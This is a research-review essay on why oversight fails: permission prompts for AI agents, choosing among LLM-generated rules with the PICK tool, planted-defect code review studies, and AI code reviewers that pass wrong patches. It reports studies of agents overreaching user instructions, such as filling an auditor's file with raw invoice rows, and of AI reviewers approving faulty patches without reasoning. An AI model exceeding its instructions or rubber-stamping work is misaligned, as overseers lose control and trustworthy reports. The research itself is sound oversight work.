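Lenient reviewers and reviewers who don't read the command need different remedies. A lenient reviewer already has a suspicion, so it may be enough to make refusing easier, to make the harm from a bad command more vivid, or to replace the yes/no question with a choice that has no threshold. Someone who doesn't read the command has no suspicion to act on, so fewer prompts might help, as might prompts that look different when the stakes are high.

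Asking users to choose between two commands helps those who approve without reading only if it makes them read. It could, since there is no longer a single "approve" button. But users can pick the first command every time just as quickly as they could click "approve", and two commands take longer to read than one. If people stopped reading because there were too many prompts, doubling the text in each could make things worse. Somebody also has to supply the second command, and the system has to stop a dangerous command from running if the user picks it.

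### Independent measurements

Two independent studies from 2026 recorded answers to both sound and faulty requests, so neither needs a false rejection rate borrowed from another study. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name shows nothing wrong, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

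Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.26 and a predicted 81% correct in a forced choice. But much of the difficulty came from the prompt, because the description did not show where the contents of report.csv had come from. A reviewer choosing between two such descriptions would still not know.

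Another twenty volunteers saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a statement of what the action would do. They approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.77. If both kinds of error are equally bad, their criterion was 0.19 above the ideal, compared with 0.75 for the conventional group. Better evidence therefore seems to have reduced acceptance bias as well as improving sensitivity, though the estimates are rough with twenty people in each group. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 in the conventional group.

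Showing reviewers more information isn't enough, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when reviewing long lists of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues showed one group the same facts as in their best display, but as a chronological log. That group approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for the best display. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

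The other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), recruited people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action approved 40.3% of the actions that overreached and 94.1% of the necessary ones.

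| Reviewers | Share of requests that were faulty | Faulty requests refused | Sound requests refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | 3% (borrowed) | 0.78 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.77 |
| Yan, every action approved separately | 39% | 60% | 5.9% | 1.81 |

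People caught many more faults where faults were common. We would expect this if reviewers become lenient, or stop reading, when nearly everything is fine, but the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and number of prompts. They also don't all mean the same thing by "faulty". In Yan's study, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the phone call probably just thought it was a good idea.

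### Prompts with more than two answers

None of these studies had people choose between a safe command and a dangerous one, so the predictions of 71% and 57% remain untested. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) did offer alternatives. In a survey before the experiment, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The experiment compared ordinary prompts with ones that let users choose how broad a permission to grant. When the agent needed permission to email a report, for example, the user could limit which files it attached and who received them.

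With the new prompts, people gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary ones, and each permission had limits. These limits reduce the damage that a careless approval can do later. The study didn't measure how often people caught a bad request, so it doesn't show that they examined requests more closely. Every option except refusal approved the current action, so a person who chose one without reading would still have let it through.

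Before the simulated day began, Yan had another 35 people set a rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow the assistant to do it, require it to ask first, or forbid it. They chose "ask", which put off the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules. The comparison is not quite fair, since people who chose "never" for a type of action weren't asked about it.

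## Regular expressions, access policies and temporal logic: choosing among candidate rule sets

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and two colleagues at Brown University, describes PICK, a tool presented in 2026 that gets several versions of a rule from a language model and helps a person choose one or reject them all. Nobody in the permission-prompt studies was choosing between two commands in this way. The researchers tested PICK on three kinds of rule.

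A regular expression is a pattern that defines a set of strings, such as all valid times of day, so that a program can check or search text. An access-control policy, such as the hospital's rule on patient records, states who may do what to which resource. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how a system must behave over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Such rules are compact and easy to misread. In a regular expression, `a*` means any number of a's, including none, and `a+` means at least one, so the two differ only on the empty string. When Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a pattern that matches valid dates, they got five dense lines of brackets and digits. Few developers could check that by reading it, and the researchers expect people to confirm such output just to get things done. PICK offers several candidates where a chatbot would offer one,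 and it has people judge concrete cases instead of the rules themselves.

### From rules to cases

PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) starts from a description in plain English and collects candidate rules, usually about four. They can come from different models, or from one model that answers several times. A designer can also create flawed candidates on purpose, either by mutation (a small mechanical change to a rule, such as swapping one symbol for another) or by building in a mistake that people commonly make with such rules.

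The tool then looks for distinguishing scenarios, which are concrete cases on which two candidates give different verdicts. Write *L*(*A*) for the set of cases that rule *A* accepts. Rules *A* and *B* disagree on two sets of cases:

*L*(*A*) ∖ *L*(*B*), which *A* accepts and *B* rejects

*L*(*B*) ∖ *L*(*A*), which *B* accepts and *A* rejects

For all three languages, a program can compute these sets and draw examples from them. If both sets are empty, the rules are equivalent even if they look different, and PICK groups them together.

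In the hospital, everyone who satisfies the "and" rule also satisfies the "or" rule, so the set of people admitted only by the "and" rule is empty. The set admitted only by the "or" rule contains everyone who meets exactly one of the conditions, such as the cook on the lunch shift or the surgeon who logs in from home. The manager now only has to decide whether this cook should be able to open a particular patient's record, and no longer has to spot the word "or" in the rule.

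PICK shows the user two scenarios at a time and uses the answers to vote on the candidates. If the user accepts a scenario, each candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and each candidate that rejects it gets a downvote. If the user rejects a scenario, the candidates that accept it get a downvote, but the others get no upvote, so a candidate can't win just because the user turned down everything else. An answer of "unsure" affects no candidate. PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes, and the last remaining candidate wins only if it has enough upvotes.

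Suppose the manager rejects the cook and a porter on duty, then accepts the surgeon and an off-duty nurse from the patient's care team. The rejections count against "or", and the acceptances count against "and". This eliminates both rules, so the manager knows that the hospital needs a third. The manager could not have learned this from a forced choice between the two.

However, the manager has now carried out four yes/no reviews, of people instead of rules, so the manager's criterion for saying yes matters again. A manager who accepted all four cases without thinking would give "or" four upvotes and "and" four downvotes, and the hospital would adopt the rule that lets the cook in. When one rule is more permissive than another, careless approval of scenarios favours the permissive one, and wrongly choosing the permissive rule is the more dangerous mistake for access to medical records.

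The method also needs rules that a computer can compare. A clause such as "staff must take reasonable care" doesn't define a set of cases that a program could compute. The method also suits some formal languages poorly. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries, partly because a person can judge a query's result only by checking it against the underlying tables.

### Four file paths

Prasad and colleagues work through a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths, which give a file's location on a computer. The language model returned four candidates, R1 to R4. The table shows each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after each answer.

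| Scenario | User's answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| `../a/` | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |
| `/a` | Accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| `//` | Reject | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

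R1 and R4 both match `/a/a`, so they each get an upvote when the user accepts it, while R2 and R3 each get a downvote. The second string, `../a/`, eliminates R3. Of the three remaining rules, only R2 fails to match `/a`, and only R1 matches `//`. PICK selects R4 after four answers. It keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because users can change earlier answers, which may bring a candidate back.

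If one downvote were enough to eliminate a rule, R4 would have won after two answers, but a user who rejected `/a/a` by mistake would have eliminated R4 immediately. The researchers started with a threshold of one, and in early trials large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two cut those shares by an average of 27%.

### Choosing from a list

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and screened them for programming experience. For the regular expressions and the access policies, they compared three groups of 50. The first group saw the description and a list of candidates, and could pick a candidate, answer that none was correct or say they were unsure. The other two groups judged scenarios, and only the second group could see the candidates while doing so. The table gives the share of people who reached the right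 answer, with the *p*-value for the difference between the first and third groups.

| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged scenarios, list visible | Judged scenarios, list hidden | *p*, first group against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression: abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% | <0.001 |
| Regular expression: Times | 62% | 66% | 84% | 0.024 |
| Regular expression: Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% | <0.001 |
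| Regular expression: VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% | 0.55 |
| Policy: Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% | 0.005 |
| Policy: Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% | 0.070 |
| Policy: Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% | 0.11 |

People who judged scenarios did better on every problem than people who chose from a list of rules, whether or not they could see the list while judging. Across the four regular expressions, people who chose from the list averaged 40%, and people who judged scenarios with the list hidden averaged 70%. For people who judged scenarios with the list visible, the advantage was significant on abWords, Dates, Accounting and Grading. The two scenario groups did not differ significantly on any problem.

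Choosing among rules was evidently hard in itself. In the abWords task, the expression had to match words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. Only 11 of the 50 people who chose from a list (22%) found the right expression, when picking at random among the four candidates and "none" would give 20%. The most popular answer, with 19 votes, was `((a|b)b)+`. It repeats a block of two letters, so it matches only words of even length and fails to match "aba", which fits the description. The correct candidate was the same expression with an optional letter at the end.

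Much like the hospital's manager, these people saw four rules side by side that differed by a few characters. Comparing them shows that two rules differ, but the reader still has to work out which cases the difference affects. Experience didn't prevent mistakes either. Thirteen of the list-choosers said they used regular expressions regularly, and none of them got both abWords and Dates right.

The scenario groups may have done better for other reasons too. They answered more questions about each problem, which may have made them think for longer. The researchers don't report how long anyone took because they considered the times unreliable, since participants could do other things in between. PICK shows scenarios in pairs on the theory that contrast helps people notice features, but the studies don't test that theory because no group saw the same scenarios one by one.

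### When every candidate is wrong

The Dates problem asked for a pattern that matches valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy. None of the four candidates did this, although participants didn't know that:

- The first allows only two digits for the year.
- The second rejects the 31st of every month and 29 February in every year.
- The third gives January and the other long months 30 days, and gives April, June, September and November 31.
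- The fourth accepts any digits in the right places, including 99/99/9999.

Of the 50 people asked to choose from the list, 13 answered that none was correct, 5 were unsure and 32 picked a candidate. Nineteen of them picked the third candidate, which accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Nobody picked the fourth. The second and third are the longest expressions in the study, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that people found them too laborious to work through and made their best guess.

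So offering a none-acceptable option didn't ensure that people used it when they should, a problem that also arises when a police lineup doesn't contain the culprit. How much of this was leniency and how much was an inability to see the faults? In abWords, 7 of the 50 list-choosers answered "none" although a correct candidate was there. If we treat "nothing here is right" as the signal, we get

*d′* = *z*(0.26) − *z*(0.14) = −0.64 + 1.08 = 0.44

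The two rates come from different problems, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that people could hardly tell a list with a correct answer from a list without one. They also had some reason to expect a correct answer, since the other three lists each contained one.

People who judged scenarios eliminated all four Dates candidates 66% to 70% of the time, but this overstates how well they understood the problem, because mistakes can lead to the same result. A rule needed four upvotes to win. If each scenario has an even chance of falling inside a given rule, a random answer upvotes that rule a quarter of the time and downvotes it half the time. The probability of four upvotes before a second downvote is then 11/243, or about 5%. With four rules, somebody clicking at random would eliminate all of them at least 80% of the time and would count as correct on Dates. The same person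 would almost always be wrong on the other three problems, so those scores are better evidence that judging scenarios helps.

### Access policies and temporal logic

For the access policies, the researchers had a language model write a correct policy and then altered it in three ways. One altered version allowed everything the correct policy allowed and more, one allowed less, and one allowed some extra requests while refusing some that the correct policy allowed. The Grading policy covers who may view and grade assignments. Such policies are tricky because one person can have two roles, such as a teaching assistant who is also a student.

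In each group that judged scenarios, two to four times as many people as in the list group eliminated every policy, including the correct one. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they did not test it for significance. But it fits the calculation above, in which scattered mistakes tend to eliminate every candidate.

A manager who ends up with no policy has to revise the request, and PICK then applies the earlier answers to the new candidates, whereas a manager who picks the wrong policy from a list may not find out until somebody opens a record they shouldn't. People who chose wrongly from a list also seemed to favour policies that allowed strictly more or strictly less than the correct one. Erring towards rejecting every candidate therefore looks preferable in this setting, provided that the manager doesn't get frustrated and approve a policy without the tool.

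All three policies were small because the researchers thought larger ones would overwhelm the list group. Real policies can cover hundreds of roles. A request has the same short form however long the policy is, so the advantage of judging scenarios might well be greater with real policies, but nobody has measured it.

For temporal logic, the PICK study instead took its candidates from two earlier studies, in which people trained in LTL had turned English descriptions into formulas. It used both right and wrong answers. One description, of a panel of coloured lights, was "Red is on in exactly one state". One wrong answer was `F(r & X(G(!r)))`, which means that at some point the red light is on and from the next moment it stays off. This formula also accepts a sequence in which the light is on for two moments before going off for good. A person can see that this sequence breaks the description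 without knowing what the symbols mean.

Fifty people from Prolific, whom the researchers did not expect to know LTL, judged scenarios for three such descriptions. They reached the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56%), while the trained people in the earlier studies had written a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time. Most of the advantage came from "exactly one state", the only description with a significant difference (*p* < 0.001 against each earlier study). Pooling all three descriptions, the researchers could conclude that the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than trained people.

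This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices had the correct one among their candidates. Recognising an answer is generally easier than producing one. But the comparison does show that people who can't read a rule can sometimes select it correctly. That may be the study's most useful result for an organisation where specialists write the policies and managers approve them.

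### Programs instead of rules

An earlier experiment found something similar with short programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested a tool called TiCoder with 15 programmers. For each of three tasks, the programmers could run the code and choose among five programs, or answer that none was correct. Four of the programs came from a language model and had bugs, and the fifth was a correct solution from the same problem set as the tasks. Each person did one task with the plain list and the other two with different versions of TiCoder.

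In one version, the programmer first saw two tests, each stating what the program should return for a given input, and marked each as right or wrong. TiCoder then removed the programs that disagreed with the programmer's answers. In the other version, the programmer saw only the input and supplied the output. On average, people found the correct program 40% of the time with the plain list, 84% after marking tests and 64% after supplying outputs. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was significant (*p* = 0.001). People reported less mental effort when they marked tests, and the time they took didn't change significantly.

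Removing one or two bad programs makes a lucky guess only slightly more likely. The tests themselves probably helped more. On one task, three people failed with the plain list, and two of them had written their own tests but hadn't thought of one that exposed the bug. Like the people who overlooked "aba", they needed to be shown the right case.

The experiment also shows how a test can mislead. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer correctly agreed with it, but when people had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, people might not have caught the mistake. Showing a scenario with a suggested verdict is still yes/no review, so some of the agreement may be acceptance bias. PICK avoids this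 risk by showing the scenario without an answer.

TiCoder also removes a program as soon as it conflicts with one answer. A programmer who marks a single test wrongly loses the correct program, and the only correct choice left is "none". PICK guards against this by waiting for a second downvote before it removes a candidate, but this requires more questions.

Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a perfect user on two sets of programming problems to see what the method could achieve. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first suggestion was correct for 67% of problems. TiCoder's top choice was correct for 82% after one simulated answer and 84% after five. But the model produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for only 87% of the problems, and even a perfect reviewer can't choose a correct program when none of the candidates is correct.

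### How many cases does it take?

If people judge scenarios, their workload depends on how many they need. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, work out the smallest set of scenarios that separates every pair of candidates. In their example, GPT-5.2 turned the university rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues" into nine formal rules, six of which were distinct. "Colleagues" could mean, for example, all other professors, professors who teach a course together, or people who work on the same project.

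Three scenarios are enough to distinguish the six readings. In one, a professor is enrolled as a student in a course taught by another professor with whom they co-teach. Anybody at the university could say whether the rule should forbid that.

With *k* scenarios, each accepted or rejected, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers. Each candidate needs its own pattern, so telling *N* candidates apart requires at least log₂ *N* scenarios, rounded up. No more than *N* − 1 are ever needed. All the candidates start in one group, and a scenario on which some of them disagree splits it. Each further scenario can be chosen to split another group, so after at most *N* − 1 scenarios each candidate is in its own group.

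Cunha and Macedo tested their methods mainly on 28 requirements from student exercises. The candidates were the instructor's correct answer and the students' most frequent mistakes. For the sets of 28 candidates where they could establish the minimum number of scenarios needed to tell all the candidates apart, that minimum averaged 8.7. If a tool chose each scenario based on earlier answers, about four were enough on average across all set sizes. The fastest method prepared every batch in under half a second.

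Those results depend on the correct rule being among the candidates and the reviewer never making a mistake. Cunha and Macedo simulated the reviewers and tested no people. The smallest batch also makes it hard to notice when either assumption fails. In the university example, three scenarios allow eight patterns of answers, and six of them each match a reading. A reviewer can get one of the three answers wrong in 18 ways, three for each reading, and at most 6 of these produce one of the two unused patterns. The rest, at least two thirds, lead to a wrong rule without any warning. Similarly, a reviewer who has a seventh meaning of "colleague" in mind may well give answers that fit one of the six.

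Extra scenarios reduce this risk because they produce more patterns that match no candidate, but they also mean more work for reviewers. In the PICK study, people who found the correct formula for the description with nine candidates judged a median of 14 scenarios, when nine candidates require at least four. If the whole batch were prepared in advance, two reviewers could judge the same scenarios separately, and any disagreement would reveal either a mistake or a difference over what the rule should do.

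### Faults that the candidates share

Distinguishing scenarios are cases on which the candidates disagree, so they can miss a fault that all the candidates share. Suppose both hospital rules also let in a nurse who is on duty and on the care team but whose access the hospital has suspended. The two rules agree about this nurse, so the nurse would never appear as a distinguishing scenario. PICK partly addresses this by letting users add their own examples, and the language model can suggest others. When a single candidate remains but needs more upvotes, PICK also draws cases that the rule accepts and cases that it rejects, and one of them might expose the fault.

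Shared faults may be common when all the candidates come from one model. *BeSpec* (2026) describes a method that revises a written specification after observing how the resulting programs behave. For comparison, the researchers had language models write 20 programs for each problem and used automatic methods to select one. With one of the models, selection solved about a quarter fewer problems than revising the specification did. The researchers suggest that many of the programs may have shared the same misreading. No people took part, but a person choosing among those programs would have faced the same difficulty.

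Candidates built from known mistakes can be used to check for particular faults, but they need to be plausible. In abWords, 19 people chose the near miss and only one chose the candidate that allowed a's and b's in any order. If an organiser plants a version as crude as that one, or as the Dates pattern that accepts 99/99/9999, few reviewers will choose it, and rejecting it shows little about how carefully they read the others.

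### The missing yes/no group

None of the groups in the PICK or TiCoder experiments reviewed a single candidate and approved or rejected it. The experiments therefore show that judging scenarios beats choosing from a list, but not that either one beats ordinary review. No published experiment seems to compare yes/no review of one formal rule set with a choice among several.

The closest measurement of yes/no review comes from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*. They showed 62 people sets of rules, written in signal temporal logic (a relative of LTL), for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Half of the rule sets were valid, and participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

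They were right 45% of the time. More often than not they answered "valid", both for valid rule sets and for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It looks like acceptance bias in the strict sense, because the faults were common and the bonus was the same for either verdict, so participants had no good reason to favour "valid". The researchers suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference to accuracy, so the notation was probably not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

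Siu and colleagues propose showing people several rule sets and asking which one is valid, but they didn't test this. The PICK results suggest that this change alone might not help much. People who chose from a list averaged 40% on regular expressions and 44% on access policies, similar to the 45% in the robot study. However, the tasks and the number of possible answers differ too much to draw a conclusion from this similarity.

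Yes/no review of formal rules can also go well. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a member of the research team with experience in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, reviewed 300 formal specifications one at a time. The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors (86%), even though fewer than 5% of the specifications were faulty. For nine of the errors, the team had already proved a theorem about the specification without noticing that the specification stated the wrong thing. The reviewer had a stake in the result and worked through a fixed set of questions about each part of a specification, unlike a paid volunteer deciding whether a whole rule set looks valid. There may also have been errors that nobody found.

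A direct comparison would not be hard to run, because *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* provides the study's data and software that reproduces its interfaces. One new group could approve or reject a single rule. Another could do the same after judging scenarios from inside and outside that rule, with no rival candidates. If the second group did as well as PICK's users, the benefit would come from the concrete cases, and the hospital could keep its ordinary approval process and add a few well-chosen examples to each draft.

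## Code review: how many planted defects reviewers find

Most programs have no formal rules that a tool could turn into test cases. Developers rely instead on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, comments on any problems, and approves it or asks for corrections. Researchers measure how many defects reviewers catch by planting some in a change and counting how many are reported.

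In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 developers each review a code change with two planted security vulnerabilities. The code wrote sensitive user data into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. One checklist was general, and the other covered only points relevant to this change.

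| Group | People | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both vulnerabilities, a sentence or two of instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. (The "eight times" in the paper's summary refers to the odds.) Most uninstructed reviewers who missed the leak said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Three who missed MD5 said finding it was not their job, and one of them assumed someone else would assess security. This is a kind of deference, though without the doubt that the hospital's manager had.

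Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction. Some people went back and found the leak after reading the relevant item, but a checklist can't make up for missing knowledge. One participant with a checklist judged MD5 to be a good choice. The older checklist studies that Braz and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms, while several others found no significant difference.

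Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same faulty code, so the results can't show whether the instruction made people better at telling faulty code from sound code or just readier to object. The detection rates may also overstate how well reviewers do, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment gave up before the end, and those who finished were probably more patient than the average reviewer.

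### Knowing that a defect is there

An earlier experiment went further by telling reviewers that they had missed something. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an input field and the program runs it. For the other 66, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both faults come from failing to check input, but 52 people (65%) found the first and only 14 (21%) found the second.

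The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity.

Leniency can hardly explain why 45 people still missed the vulnerability after the warning, because someone who knows that the code is faulty has no reason to approve it. Some of them had found another bug and mistaken it for the vulnerability. A few other people had noticed the SQL injection the first time but had not been sure enough to report it. Their criterion for reporting was too strict, and the warning corrected it. More often, people said they had needed a reminder to think about security at all.

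A reviewer who must choose between a sound version and a broken one also learns that a defect is present. This experiment measures the effect of that knowledge without a comparison. With it, reviewers found nearly half of the missed defects when the fault was a textbook case and about one in eight when it wasn't.

Pointing out an actual defect can help reviewers more than a general warning. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli gave each of 85 developers one of two code changes to review. Each change had three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. In the first change, the matching bugs were methods that would crash if passed an empty value, which reviewers seldom check for. Among developers who saw the comment, 13 of 21 found the other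 bug of this type, compared with 2 of 17 among those who didn't see it.

In the other change, the comment pointed out a mistake in handling an unusual input, which reviewers normally look for, and it made no clear difference (10 of 22 against 8 of 25). An example of a fault therefore seems to help most when the reviewer wouldn't have thought of that kind of fault. The researchers had also expected comments to distract people from the remaining bug. Across both changes, 27 of 43 people who saw a comment found that bug, compared with 30 of 42 who didn't. Neither change showed a significant loss, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

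### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals ran similar experiments on peer review long before this. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors, or about 25%. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not significantly change that number.

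Hiding the authors' names from reviewers cut their odds of recommending rejection by about half, although the estimate is imprecise. These reviewers seem to have seen as many faults as the others but needed more or worse faults before recommending rejection.

The rate per error also understates how often a review could stop a bad paper, because finding one serious error may be enough to reject it. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of spotting each of the eight errors, 90% of reviewers would find at least one. A reviewer checking a patch with a single defect has only one such chance.

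*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses a later trial at the *BMJ* that tested whether training helps. The trial randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a day of face-to-face teaching, a self-taught package or no training. Over several months they reviewed up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes new practices in scientific publishing, both kinds of training helped reviewers find more major errors at first, but the benefit had gone six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper was badly flawed, the trial can't show whether they had better judgement or were just more severe, which would have required including sound papers.

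### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Planted defects can also be used to estimate how many natural ones remain, a method known as error seeding. Suppose an organiser plants *S* defects and reviewers find *s* of them, along with *n* natural defects. If they find natural defects at the same rate as planted ones, and *N* is the unknown number of natural defects, then

*n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, so *N* = *nS*/*s*

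If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted defects and 18 natural ones, the estimated total of natural defects is 18 × 20/12 = 30, which leaves an estimated 12 still to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing tagged fish and checking what share of a later catch has tags.

The estimate is rough when there are few planted defects. Finding 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of natural defects between 23 and 47. The organiser also has to check that each of the 18 reported natural defects is real, and remove the undiscovered planted ones before anyone uses the program.

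The main objection is that planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. The two vulnerabilities in Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment show how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 100 unchecked quantities, and its owner plants SQL injections to measure how well reviewers find defects. If the reviewers find 21% of the natural defects and 65% of the planted ones, the formula gives 21/0.65, or about 32 natural defects, so the owner would believe that 11 remained when there were actually 79.

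It is difficult to match planted defects to natural ones because their relative difficulty can change with the instructions reviewers get. In the 2022 experiment, uninstructed reviewers found the use of MD5 seven times as often as the data leak, but reviewers told to look for security issues found the use of MD5 only 1.3 times as often as the leak. Reintroducing defects the team has made in the past would probably be safer than inventing new ones, although the team only knows about past defects that somebody eventually found.

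Detection rates for planted defects also can't, on their own, separate sensitivity (how well reviewers tell flawed work from sound work) from criterion (how readily they object). That requires knowing how often the same reviewers object to sound work, which most of these experiments did not measure.

### AI reviewers that pass wrong patches

AI agents now write many of the changes that need review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes that open-source projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for changes written by people. Many teams also have a second AI model check each patch, and recent studies test these AI reviewers on both sound and faulty code.

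Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Nobody had planted the defects, and they were hard to find by design because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. Each model could read the whole program, run it and write its own tests, and it reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

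The last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the published counts.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | *d′* | Threshold *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
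| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

More effort seems to have made Opus, the largest model, better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, without changing how strict it was. Haiku, the smallest, caught more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but it also rejected more correct ones, so it mainly became stricter. These estimates are rough, because 6% of the correct patches is only two patches.

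At low effort, Opus gave a verdict without any prior reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved the patch all 18 times, and 6 of those approvals were wrong. That looks much like a person approving a prompt without reading it, though the model may have skipped the reasoning because those patches seemed simple.

Some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals, because not all of the 55 wrong patches are clearly wrong. An AI model that checked the labels judged that in 32 cases the failing test covered behaviour that wasn't in the original request. It judged that the request required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, and at high effort Opus and Sonnet each accepted just one of those 6 patches.

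The written feedback also supports this. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. The instructions said to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so the models had apparently decided that the defects they found weren't serious enough. A stricter threshold could turn these reviews into rejections, but it wouldn't change the 106 reviews that raised no concern.

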